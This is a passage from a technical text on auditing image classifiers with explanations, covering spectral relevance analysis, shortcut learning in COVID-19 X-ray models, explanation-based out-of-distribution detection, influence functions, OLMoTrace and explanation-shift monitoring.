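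### Sorting heatmaps by machine

Looking through heatmaps one by one is slow, and a person may stop before reaching the revealing ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, for example a grid of 20 by 20 cells, adding up the scores in each cell.
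3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it. Let $W$ be the matrix with $w_{ij} = 1$ if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap. Compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ and group the heatmaps using its eigenvectors.
4. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of well-separated groups. Inspect those groups.

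An optional fifth step draws the groups as a two-dimensional map.

Four heatmaps that form two linked pairs illustrate the idea. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two separate pairs. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joins one heatmap in each pair, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2.00 and 2.10. The pairs are no longer completely separate, but the jump after the second value still indicates two groups. (For real data, the researchers used a rescaled version of $L$ so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.)

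The analysis sorted the older classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. Heatmaps in one group marked a horse and rider, those in another marked hurdles and similar surroundings, and those in the other two marked the source tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. Neither the horse photographs nor the network's heatmaps for them separated into distinct groups. The grouping therefore reflects how the older classifier made its decisions, not just which pictures look alike.

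The analysis also exposed a flaw in the network, which had looked sound on horses. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand and missed the flaw. The network only accepts square images, so they had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. In pictures of aeroplanes in flight, the padding usually produced plain blue strips at the top and bottom, and one group of aeroplane heatmaps marked those strips.

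To test the hypothesis, the researchers padded the images in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise by the most and plain sky blue by much less. Noise might have lowered the score simply because it is unusual at a border. But on pictures without aeroplanes, adding a plain border of a fitting colour raised the aeroplane score. The border had more effect at the top and bottom than at the sides, as the heatmaps suggested. The researchers predicted that the network would give many false alarms if used with a camera pointed at the sky, but they did not test this. The network still relied mostly on the aeroplane itself.

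### Chest X-rays for COVID-19

In 2020, many research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Most of them had taken the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. An earlier study of pneumonia, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), suggests how well the source alone can predict a diagnosis. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients from two hospital systems only by how common pneumonia was in their system achieved an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network achieved 0.931 on X-rays from those two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

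In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined the COVID-19 models. Research groups had published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, so the team had to rebuild them. It audited hundreds, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team used two datasets. One was built the usual way, with negatives from a single American hospital and positives mostly from figures in scientific articles. The other took both from the same region of Spain, which the team expected to be safer.

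| Training data | AUROC on held-out X-rays | AUROC on the other dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American hospital and published figures | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues say the first drop halved performance, which is right if performance is measured from chance (0.49 above chance before the drop and 0.26 above it after). The Spanish data were no safer.

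In this case, the explanations were used to diagnose a failure that was already known. Performance can drop on new data even if a model does not rely on spurious features. For instance, the two datasets may have defined the task differently, since the articles may have favoured X-rays with visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The team relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, with an AUROC of 0.973 on held-out X-rays and 0.74 on the other dataset, and it also remained with simpler models.

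For the heatmaps, the team used a method called expected gradients, which scores pixel $i$ of an image $x$ by

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where $x'$ is a random reference image (here a negative X-ray from the training data) and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method follows the model's gradient along the way from the reference to the image. For the toy model $2x_1 + x_2$ it gives 2 and 4, the same as the Shapley values. The team also tested whether these scores were faithful. They took 100 X-rays that the model had called negative and replaced the 10% of pixels with the largest scores. This changed the output more than replacing random pixels did.

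Some heatmaps marked the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Others marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body, arrows and notes on the image, the image corners, or the diaphragm. For more hypotheses, the team trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, but also the letters and the image borders. The classifiers usually gave the altered images the opposite label, but this could not show which changes mattered.

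The team swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray by hand. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image. For the positive image, it fell only from almost 100% to about 99%, though this is still a large change on the log-odds scale that the team used. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps affected the prediction for the positive image more than the marker swap did, and only four did for the negative image. The team also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative X-ray, where they tend to be in positive ones. This raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%, which wouldn't change the diagnosis on its own, but a model can add up many such clues.

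The explanations also helped to judge the score on the new hospitals. Models could be trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, with good results on both datasets. If one sex is infected more often in both places, a classifier can use sex as a shortcut and still do well at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that a test on outside data may not be enough to reveal a bad model, and that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. This is a good reason to inspect explanations even when labelled data from a new source are available.

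However, Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, that a system might appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems only become clear over many images.

### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, usually without task labels, to turn inputs into useful lists of numbers. A flaw in the foundation model can affect every classifier that uses it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such flaws with a method that explains why a model treats two images as similar. The method splits the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image.

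In one of their cases, which again concerns COVID-19, they trained a small classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. It reached 88.6% accuracy, counting both classes equally. The classifier was right about every X-ray from the American hospital that supplied only negatives, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative X-rays from the more varied collection that supplied the positives. The explanations showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of positive X-rays as similar because both had writing on them, which may explain the errors, since writing does not separate positives from negatives well in the varied collection. Finding this reliance on writing did not require knowing which collection an image came from, or even having a diagnostic task in mind.

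General-purpose models had similar flaws. CLIP relied on a printed logo when it compared pictures of garbage trucks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself, but when they compared pictures of fish, they responded to the people holding the fish. The researchers then changed the data so that the suspicious feature no longer helped.

| Model and task | Change to the data | Before | After |
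| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, 8 kinds of truck | Logo added to every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, 16 kinds of fish | Only pictures with people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, 16 kinds of fish | Only pictures with people | 83.1% | 75.6% |

These drops are real but modest, much smaller than the newsgroup classifier's. Fish may also be harder to identify in pictures with people, whatever the model relies on. That probably doesn't fully explain the drops, though, because a model trained with labels was generally more stable under the same changes.

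Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a detector for faulty products, and used an explanation of its predictions to make a forecast that was later confirmed. The detector compares a photograph of a product with photographs of good ones and raises an alarm if the nearest are too far away. Heatmaps mostly marked the defect, with some weight on the background, so a person who looked only at them might well have approved the detector. Kauffmann and colleagues then expressed the same explanation in terms of spatial frequencies, which separate coarse shapes from fine grain, and found that the background's share came mainly from the fine grain.

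The researchers therefore predicted that the detector would do worse on smoothed images. When they switched to a method of shrinking the photographs that removes fine grain, the detector missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%. The new method produced higher-quality photographs, so a factory could easily have made the same change without expecting any harm.

### How far the successes generalise

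The cases above show that the check can work, but not how often it does, because published cases are mostly successes. Researchers who inspect explanations and find nothing odd rarely write a paper about it, and those who overlook a flaw can't report it. In several of these cases, the researchers also had good reason to expect a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues chose a collection with known defects, and DeGrave and colleagues suspected the X-ray models because of how others had assembled the data.

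The PASCAL VOC study comes closest to counting such cases, since it applied the same analysis to two models and twenty classes. It describes clear problems in four of these forty combinations. The older classifier relied on tags for horses, water for boats and plain sky for aeroplanes, and the network relied on padding for aeroplanes. But the researchers looked closely only at the combinations that stood out, so they may have missed flaws in the other thirty-six.

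Most of the flaws were also easy to recognize, because a tag, a word or a patch of snow has a definite place in the input and obviously shouldn't matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a flaw that is harder to recognize. In a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. The researchers found this by training networks to look for those differences, not by inspecting explanations. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so a heatmap would have had no obvious spot to mark, and a person reading it might have seen nothing wrong. Estimating how often the check misses a flaw requires models whose flaws are known in advance, so other researchers have planted defects on purpose.

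## Can an explanation show that a single input is unlike the training data?

In the cases above, people read the explanations. This is practical for an audit before release, but not for every input a deployed classifier receives. Researchers have therefore turned explanations into scores that a program can compute for a single input. When the score passes a threshold, the program flags the input as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the inputs the training distribution produces. The classifier can then decline to answer or refer the case to a person.

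Some of these scores start from a feature attribution. Others start from training examples, either those the network processes most like the new input or those that influenced its answer. Some detectors need no explanation and very little compute, so an explanation is worth computing only if it detects inputs unlike the training data better than they do.

### Detectors that use no explanation

A neural network computes a raw score $z_j$ for each class $j$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$. The simplest detector flags an input as unlike the training data when the highest probability, called the network's confidence, is low. It often fails because confidence can be high even for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

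The energy score, $-\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, depends on the overall level of the raw scores $z_j$, which doesn't affect confidence. Suppose a two-class network gives one image raw scores of 10 and 5, and another image 5 and 0. Its confidence is 99.3% for both, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. The energy is about −10 for the first image and −5 for the second. Unfamiliar images tend to have higher energy, so the second image is more likely to be unfamiliar.

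Other common detectors include the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far the network's internal activations are from those of training images, and ReAct and ASH, which trim the activations before computing a score.

### The size of an explanation

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score an image by the number of pixels in its explanation. An explanation here is a set of pixels that, if they keep their values, guarantee the label even when every other pixel changes by up to $\varepsilon$. (The sufficient reasons described earlier let the other features take any value.) Their method, VeriX+, first considers the pixels that are likely to matter least. A verification tool checks whether the label could change if a pixel varied together with those already left out of the explanation. If it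 could, the method keeps the pixel.

The toy model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ shows what the size measures. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 5$ the output is 11. Each feature can move by up to 1, and the label is "high" if the output is above a threshold. The output can fall to 10 if only $x_2$ moves, to 9 if only $x_1$ moves, and to 8 if both do.

| Threshold | Features that must stay fixed | Size of explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
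| 7.5 | none | 0 |
| 9.5 | $x_1$ | 1 |
| 10.5 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2 |

The explanation gets larger as the input gets closer to the point where the label flips, so its size measures how fragile the prediction is. A large explanation is a sign that the input is unlike the training data only to the extent that predictions on such inputs are more fragile.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, the size of an explanation often showed whether an input was unlike the training data. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and computed explanations for 300 digits, 300 pictures of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 collection, and 300 traffic signs, all in greyscale. Explanation size separated the digits from the CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 0.93 and from the traffic signs with an AUROC of 0.98, better than the network's confidence did in both cases.

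However, explanations were also larger for ordinary digits that a network got wrong. For another small network, they averaged 177 of the 784 pixels when the prediction was right and 399 when it was wrong. A large explanation may therefore only mean that a digit is badly written. An unfamiliar image whose label is hard to flip would get a small explanation and pass as familiar. The method is also slow, taking about 42 seconds per digit for a network with only 20 neurons in its last hidden layer.

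### Abnormal gradients

*GAIA* (2023) uses the gradients from which many heatmaps are made. Each layer of an image network produces feature maps, grids of numbers that show where in the image a pattern occurs. When the image is familiar, many of these numbers have no effect on the predicted class's score, so their gradients are zero. Far fewer gradients are zero for an unfamiliar image, and the resulting heatmap is messy.

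One version of the detector computes the share $d_k$ of non-zero gradients in each feature map $k$ and combines the shares into a single score, $\sqrt{\sum_k d_k^2}$. A second version uses the average gradient in each map instead. Neither version compares the new input with training images, though a developer still needs some familiar inputs to set the threshold.

The score does not show which parts of the image mattered. The network could recognise one horse picture by the horse and another by a source tag, and both could have the same share of non-zero gradients. The method therefore measures input coverage at best.

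### Heatmaps of what is new

Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second network to draw heatmaps of the unfamiliar parts of an image. This network, the decoder, receives the classifier's last internal representation of the image and the predicted class. Its training works as follows:

1. For each image from the classifier's training data, the correct heatmap is blank.
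2. For each image from a separate collection of outliers, find the training image of the predicted class whose internal representation is closest. The correct heatmap is the difference between the two images, pixel by pixel.
3. Train the decoder to reproduce these heatmaps.

The detector's score for a new image is the average strength of its heatmap.

These heatmaps are a direct attempt to measure input coverage. They show how the image differs from the training data, not what the prediction relied on, so they are not feature attributions. As Hornauer and Belagiannis brightened a picture of a horse, more of the heatmap lit up. They count such pictures as OOD, although the correct label is still "horse" and a classifier with a robust rule might get it right.

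### Comparison with typical explanations

A different approach is to compare the explanation of a new prediction with the usual explanations for the same class. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, treat each neuron in an internal layer as a concept, such as "feather" or "water", and use layer-wise relevance propagation to score how much each concept contributed to the prediction. They collect these scores in a vector $\nu$ for every training image of a class, and fit a mixture of bell curves to the vectors:

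$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i).$$

Each centre $\mu_i$ is a prototype, a typical way the model arrives at that class, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight in the mixture. The flamingo class, for instance, has separate prototypes for different distances and perspectives. A new prediction is suspect if $p(\nu)$ is low.

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ records which concepts usually vary together. The density around a prototype depends on the squared distance $(\nu - \mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (\nu - \mu_i)$. Suppose two concepts each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are one unit above their usual level, the squared distance is about 1. If one is a unit above and the other a unit below, the squared distance is 20. The method can therefore flag an unusual combination of concepts even when each is within its normal range.

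The method also shows why it flagged an input. For one flamingo, "water" contributed more than usual to the prediction and "red" contributed less. It flagged a correctly labelled ostrich because the bird was behind a fence and the network had used the fence in its prediction.

An explanation can be typical and still be bad. The usual explanation for the class "carton" included a watermark that lies over many of the training pictures, so a prediction that relied on the watermark would pass. The network also labelled a blurry scene "Windsor tie", and the detector accepted this because many training pictures of ties were blurry too. So this check indicates whether the model is using one of its usual rules, which makes it closer to a measure of rule coverage than the other scores. A person still has to judge whether those rules are valid, but only once for each prototype instead of once for each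 input.

### How much the explanations add

The table compares three of these methods with the model's confidence and with the best other detector in the same study. Each figure is an AUROC averaged over several collections of unfamiliar images. The figures for Dreyer and colleagues are also averaged over three networks. The studies used different collections, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

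| Method | Classifier's training data | With explanation | Confidence | Best without attributions or heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GAIA* | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.895 | 0.950 (nearest neighbours) |
| *GAIA* | ImageNet | 0.919 | 0.793 | 0.934 (ASH) |
| Hornauer and Belagiannis | CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.923 (Mahalanobis) |
| Hornauer and Belagiannis | Tiny ImageNet | 0.853 | 0.722 | 0.855 (ReAct) |
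| Dreyer and colleagues | CUB-200 (birds) | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.920 (confidence) |
| Dreyer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.872 | 0.855 | 0.895 (energy) |
| Dreyer and colleagues | ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.991 | 0.959 | 0.996 (energy) |

The explanation-based scores beat confidence in all seven rows, but another detector beats them in four. Those losses are small, and they include both rows for ImageNet, the largest collection. The comparison favours the heatmaps of Hornauer and Belagiannis, because their decoder was trained on at least 10,000 outlier images and the rival methods had no such training. *GAIA* needs no tuning, while the ASH detector that beat it is sensitive to its settings. However, *GAIA* does worse on transformers, the type of network behind most recent large models.

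A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At a threshold where *GAIA* accepts 95% of familiar ImageNet pictures, it also accepts 37% of unfamiliar ones. Among 10,000 pictures of which 100 are unfamiliar, it would flag 63 unfamiliar and 495 familiar pictures, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. ASH would catch 68 of the 100 with the same number of false alarms.

An attribution comes from the same network and input that other detectors use, so it is not obvious that it should help. It could help by picking out the activations that matter for the prediction. Dreyer and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tried to tell apart closely related animals, such as different cats. Their method reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.83 with relevance scores, depending on the network, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 with average activations.

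But an explanation can also leave out what a detector needs. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, test this by rebuilding the network's internal representation from a small set of concepts and running the detector on the result. The share of its performance that survives is

$$\eta = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}.$$

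If the detector's AUROC falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, only a quarter of its advantage over chance (0.5) remains. Choi and colleagues found that concepts learned to explain a classifier do not carry over directly to the detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. A set of concepts can be enough to reproduce the label "dolphin" but not to tell real dolphins from unfamiliar pictures that the classifier also labels "dolphin". They also warn that attributions may look alike for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so a person who compares heatmaps by eye may not notice a difference.

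### Easy benchmarks and subtle shifts

MNIST digits are pale strokes on a black background and look very different from photographs of traffic signs. Average brightness alone might separate the two fairly well, so an AUROC of 0.98 on this task is weak evidence that a method would detect a change of scanner in a hospital.

Scores can fall sharply when the unfamiliar images are more like the training images. One of *GAIA*'s tests used a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures of a hundred kinds of object. The version that counts non-zero gradients separated CIFAR-100 pictures from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.97, but from Tiny ImageNet, which also shows everyday objects, with only 0.73. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-100 pictures also accepted 87% of the Tiny ImageNet ones. The version that uses average gradients scored higher on Tiny ImageNet, at 0.90, but nobody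 could have known in advance which version to choose.

The benchmarks also test a different problem from the one a developer usually has. *GAIA* defines an OOD input as one whose correct label is not among the classifier's classes. A digit classifier is wrong about a traffic sign whatever it answers, so flagging the sign is always right. But a patient at a new hospital either has pneumonia or does not, and the classifier may well give the correct answer even if the X-ray looks slightly different. The developer wants to know whether that difference matters. A detector that flagged every X-ray from the new hospital and no others would have a perfect AUROC but would not answer that question.

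The reverse error, failing to flag an input that the model gets wrong, is probably worse. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to flag the green 3s from the first section, because the training data included some, but the colour-based classifier still got them wrong.

### Neighbours inside the network

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for training examples that the network processes in the same way as the new input, and check whether their labels agree with the prediction:

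1. Run all training examples through the network and store the output of every layer.
2. Run the new input $x$ through the network. At each layer, find the $k$ training examples with the most similar output (they used $k = 75$).
3. For each possible label $j$, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This count, $\alpha(x, j)$, is the nonconformity of the label.
4. Compute the same count for a few hundred held-out examples, using their correct labels. Let $p_j(x)$ be the share of these examples whose count is at least $\alpha(x, j)$.
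5. Predict the label with the largest $p_j(x)$. That largest value is the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose ten held-out examples have counts of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20. If the best label for a new input has a count of 5, three of the ten counts are at least as high, so the credibility is 0.3. If the count were 30, the credibility would be 0. Credibility therefore has a clear meaning that softmax confidence lacks. A developer who flags every input with credibility below 0.1 will wrongly flag no more than about one familiar input in ten.

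Papernot and McDaniel compared average credibility with average confidence on unfamiliar images.

| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Average credibility | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 pictures | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

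Credibility should be low on unfamiliar images, but its low averages there exaggerate its advantage over confidence. It is also lower than confidence on many familiar images. On ordinary house numbers, credibility is spread from 0 to 1, while confidence is almost always above 0.8. Averages on unfamiliar images alone therefore don't measure how well either score separates them from familiar ones. In the *GAIA* comparison, a simpler nearest-neighbour detector reached an AUROC of 0.950 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.846 on ImageNet.

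The neighbours measure how well the training data covers an input, but their similarity to it is judged in the network's own representation, which depends on what the network has learned. In the colour example, if colour dominates the representation, the nearest neighbours of a green 3 are green 8s. Their labels all match the wrong prediction, "8", so its credibility is high. A person who looked at the neighbours would notice at once that they have the wrong shape, which the credibility score doesn't show.

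Papernot and McDaniel examined the nearest training images for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used image classifier had labelled "basketball". Other researchers had studied this error as a case of racial bias. The ten nearest training images with that label showed seven black and three white basketball players, and the basketballs looked much like the football and were also in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the football out, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest images now showed white tennis players on green lawns. So the ball probably contributed to the first label, though skin colour may have too.

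### Influence functions

Neighbours are examples that the network processes similarly, but they may not be the ones that caused its answer. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example $z_t$ (the penalty for predicting it badly) would change if a training example $z$ had slightly more weight in training. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, give the formula as

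$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

- $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the trained network's parameters.
- $\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It describes how that example pushes on each parameter.
- $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how sharply that loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse turns the push into an actual change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat.
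- $\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)$ turns the change in the parameters into a change in the test loss.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, which it predicts for every input, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, and that 100 training labels average 3. Training then sets $\theta = 3$, and $H = 1$. The gradient is $3 - 6 = -3$ for a training example with label 6 and $3 - 4 = -1$ for a test example with label 4. The influence is $-(-1)(1)(-3) = -3$, so more weight on that training example would lower the test loss. Removing one of $n$ examples changes the loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$, so removing this one would increase it by about 0.03. Retraining without the example gives an increase of 0.031.

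The estimate is good here because the loss is a simple bowl with one lowest point. The formula assumes this shape, but the losses of deep networks don't have it. Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining a small network that classifies iris flowers. The rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 without it. In a related test, widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The estimates were also much better for some test examples than for others. On ImageNet, the results of retraining were themselves noisy, so there was no reliable standard to compare the estimates with.

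Small changes to the test input can also affect influence. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) points out that only the first factor in the formula, $\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)$, depends on the test input. A slight change in the input shifts this gradient in all of the network's parameters at once. In a simple network, the effect on influence grows with the number of input features, which is in the thousands for an image.

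Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) consider the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examine how researchers validate the estimates in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. Retraining a deep network can produce quite different parameters with a similar loss, so some of the disagreement may come from the retraining rather than the formula.

Using influence to check coverage has two further problems. First, the formula needs the test example's correct label, which is usually missing. The developer can substitute the predicted label, but then the result shows which training examples support the prediction, whether or not it is right. Second, some training example always ranks as the "most influential", even when the input is unlike anything in training. Influence is better suited to checking rule coverage, because the top examples may suggest what the model learned from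 them. Researchers also use it to look for answers that a model gave for unusual reasons.

Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, apply a similar idea to the explanation itself. They recompute an explanation after each training step and attribute the change to the example used in that step. A developer who finds a suspicious explanation could use this to look for the training examples behind it. So far they have tried it on two small tables, of 442 diabetes patients and 1,000 loan applicants, and only for explanations of how much a person would have to change to get a better decision.

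### Tracing a language model's text

Language models have far more training data than these classifiers, so checking what the data contained is harder. *TRAK* (2023) tests attribution methods on fact tracing, the task of finding the training texts that cause a model to state a fact. The test uses facts that a model gets right only after additional training on a set of abstracts. A method scores well if it retrieves abstracts that express the same fact. However, an abstract can express a fact without being the reason the model learned it.

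Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, consider influence functions too expensive for trillions of words and search for exact matches instead. Their system covers OLMo, a family of language models whose complete training data are public. For the largest model, that means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system works as follows:

1. Find every passage in the model's answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. Passages must consist of whole words and cannot run across a full stop or a line break.
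2. Multiply the overall frequencies of the tokens in each passage, and keep the passages with the smallest products. These tend to be long or contain rare words. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the answer.

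The first step is fast because the system stores all positions in the training data sorted alphabetically by the text that follows them. Finding a passage is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. An average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

A match shows that the training data contained those words, which is the narrowest form of input coverage. In one example, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and the system found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training data. The model had seen that step, but it could still have combined the steps in a new way.

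*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the system as a way to identify memorised content, with a short biography of Celine Dion as its example. Liu and colleagues are more careful, and say that a retrieved document should not count as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. Their caution seems right for short passages, such as one match in the biography, "performing at a young age and gained", which a model could write without having memorised any particular page.

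A missing match shows even less. First, a passage without a highlight may still occur in the training data, because the second step discards most matches, keeping at most 23 passages for an answer of 458 tokens. Second, the training data may contain the same content in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables. Every changed name interrupts the match, so the system finds only short fragments that many documents share. The system did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Yet a model trained on the original code would probably be well prepared for the renamed version.

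For checking coverage, it would also make more sense to search for the prompt than for the answer, since the test distribution consists of inputs, and the same index could do that. But most prompts longer than a sentence or two don't appear word for word in the training data, so finding no match would be normal even for a routine question. The developer would again have to decide how similar a training text must be to count as a match.

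## Can a batch of explanations show that the data have changed?

Some changes in the data do not show up in any single input. If green 3s make up 2% of the 3s in training but half of the 3s after deployment, each green 3 still resembles examples from training, and only their share has changed. To notice this, a developer has to compare whole batches, usually without labels. The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) places this check after a deployed model makes its predictions but before anyone acts on them, when nobody knows the correct answers yet.

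### How the detector works

Mougan and colleagues compare batches of explanations instead of batches of inputs. An explanation shift is a difference between the distribution of explanations on training-like data and on new data. They detect it in tabular data as follows:

1. Compute Shapley values for held-out inputs from the training source. (The training inputs themselves would be a poor reference, because the model may have overfitted to them.)
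2. Compute Shapley values for the new inputs.
3. Train a second classifier, the detector, to tell from the Shapley values alone whether an explanation belongs to a held-out input or a new one.
4. Measure the detector's AUROC on explanations that it did not see during its own training.

If the new data look the same as the old to the model, the detector will do no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. The AUROC needed to indicate a shift depends on the batch size. With $n$ explanations of each kind in step 4, the AUROC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$, which is 0.04 for 100 explanations and 0.004 for 10,000. A score of 0.55 could therefore easily be chance with 100 explanations, but would be strong evidence of a shift with 10,000.

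The detector is often a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the attributions. Its weights show which features' attributions have changed.

### What Shapley values ignore and what they keep

A test on the inputs can detect a shift when any feature changes, even one the model never uses. A test on Shapley values can avoid this, because a feature that has no effect on the output gets a score of zero. In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted decision trees (a model that adds up the outputs of many small trees) on three features, only two of which determined the target. They then raised the third feature by 1 in the new data. The inputs were different, but the distributions of predictions and explanations stayed the same.

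Whether an unused feature gets a Shapley value of zero depends on how the method fills in hidden features. The interventional definition draws their values from the data regardless of the known features, while the conditional definition uses only values that are plausible given the known features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model without body mass index to predict death within five years. The interventional values gave body mass index a score of zero, but the conditional values gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model uses. With conditional values, a change in an unused feature can therefore still set off the detector.

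Explanations also keep all the information in the predictions. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average, so two inputs with different predictions must differ in at least one score. Whenever the distribution of predictions changes, the distribution of explanations therefore changes too. A detector can still miss the change. For instance, a logistic regression may not detect that attributions have become more spread out around the same average.

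The argument also needs the same average for both batches. If every prediction rose by 3 and the developer recomputed the average on the new data, the sums would be the same as before. The reference should therefore stay fixed at the training data. (In the switch example it had to come from the test data, but the aim there was to rank the features that matter in the test data, not to detect a change.)

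### A shift that does no harm

An example from Mougan and colleagues shows that explanations can change while predictions do not. The model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, which is also the true rule. In training, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, these ranges are swapped. The training averages are 0.5 and 1.5, so the Shapley values are $x_1 - 0.5$ and $x_2 - 1.5$.

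| | Training | New data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of $x_1$ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Range of $x_2$ | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Mean attribution of $x_1$ | 0 | +1 |
| Mean attribution of $x_2$ | 0 | −1 |
| Predictions | 1 to 3, mean 2 | 1 to 3, mean 2 |

The predictions have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so a test on them would not detect the change. (The paper calls this distribution uniform, but the sum of two independent uniform variables is triangular, and here values near 2 are the most common.) The attributions of $x_1$ are at most 0.5 in training and at least 0.5 in the new data, so the explanation shift detector would reach an AUROC of 1.

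Yet the model is still perfectly accurate, because the sum is still the right answer, so even the strongest possible alarm can occur without any loss of accuracy.

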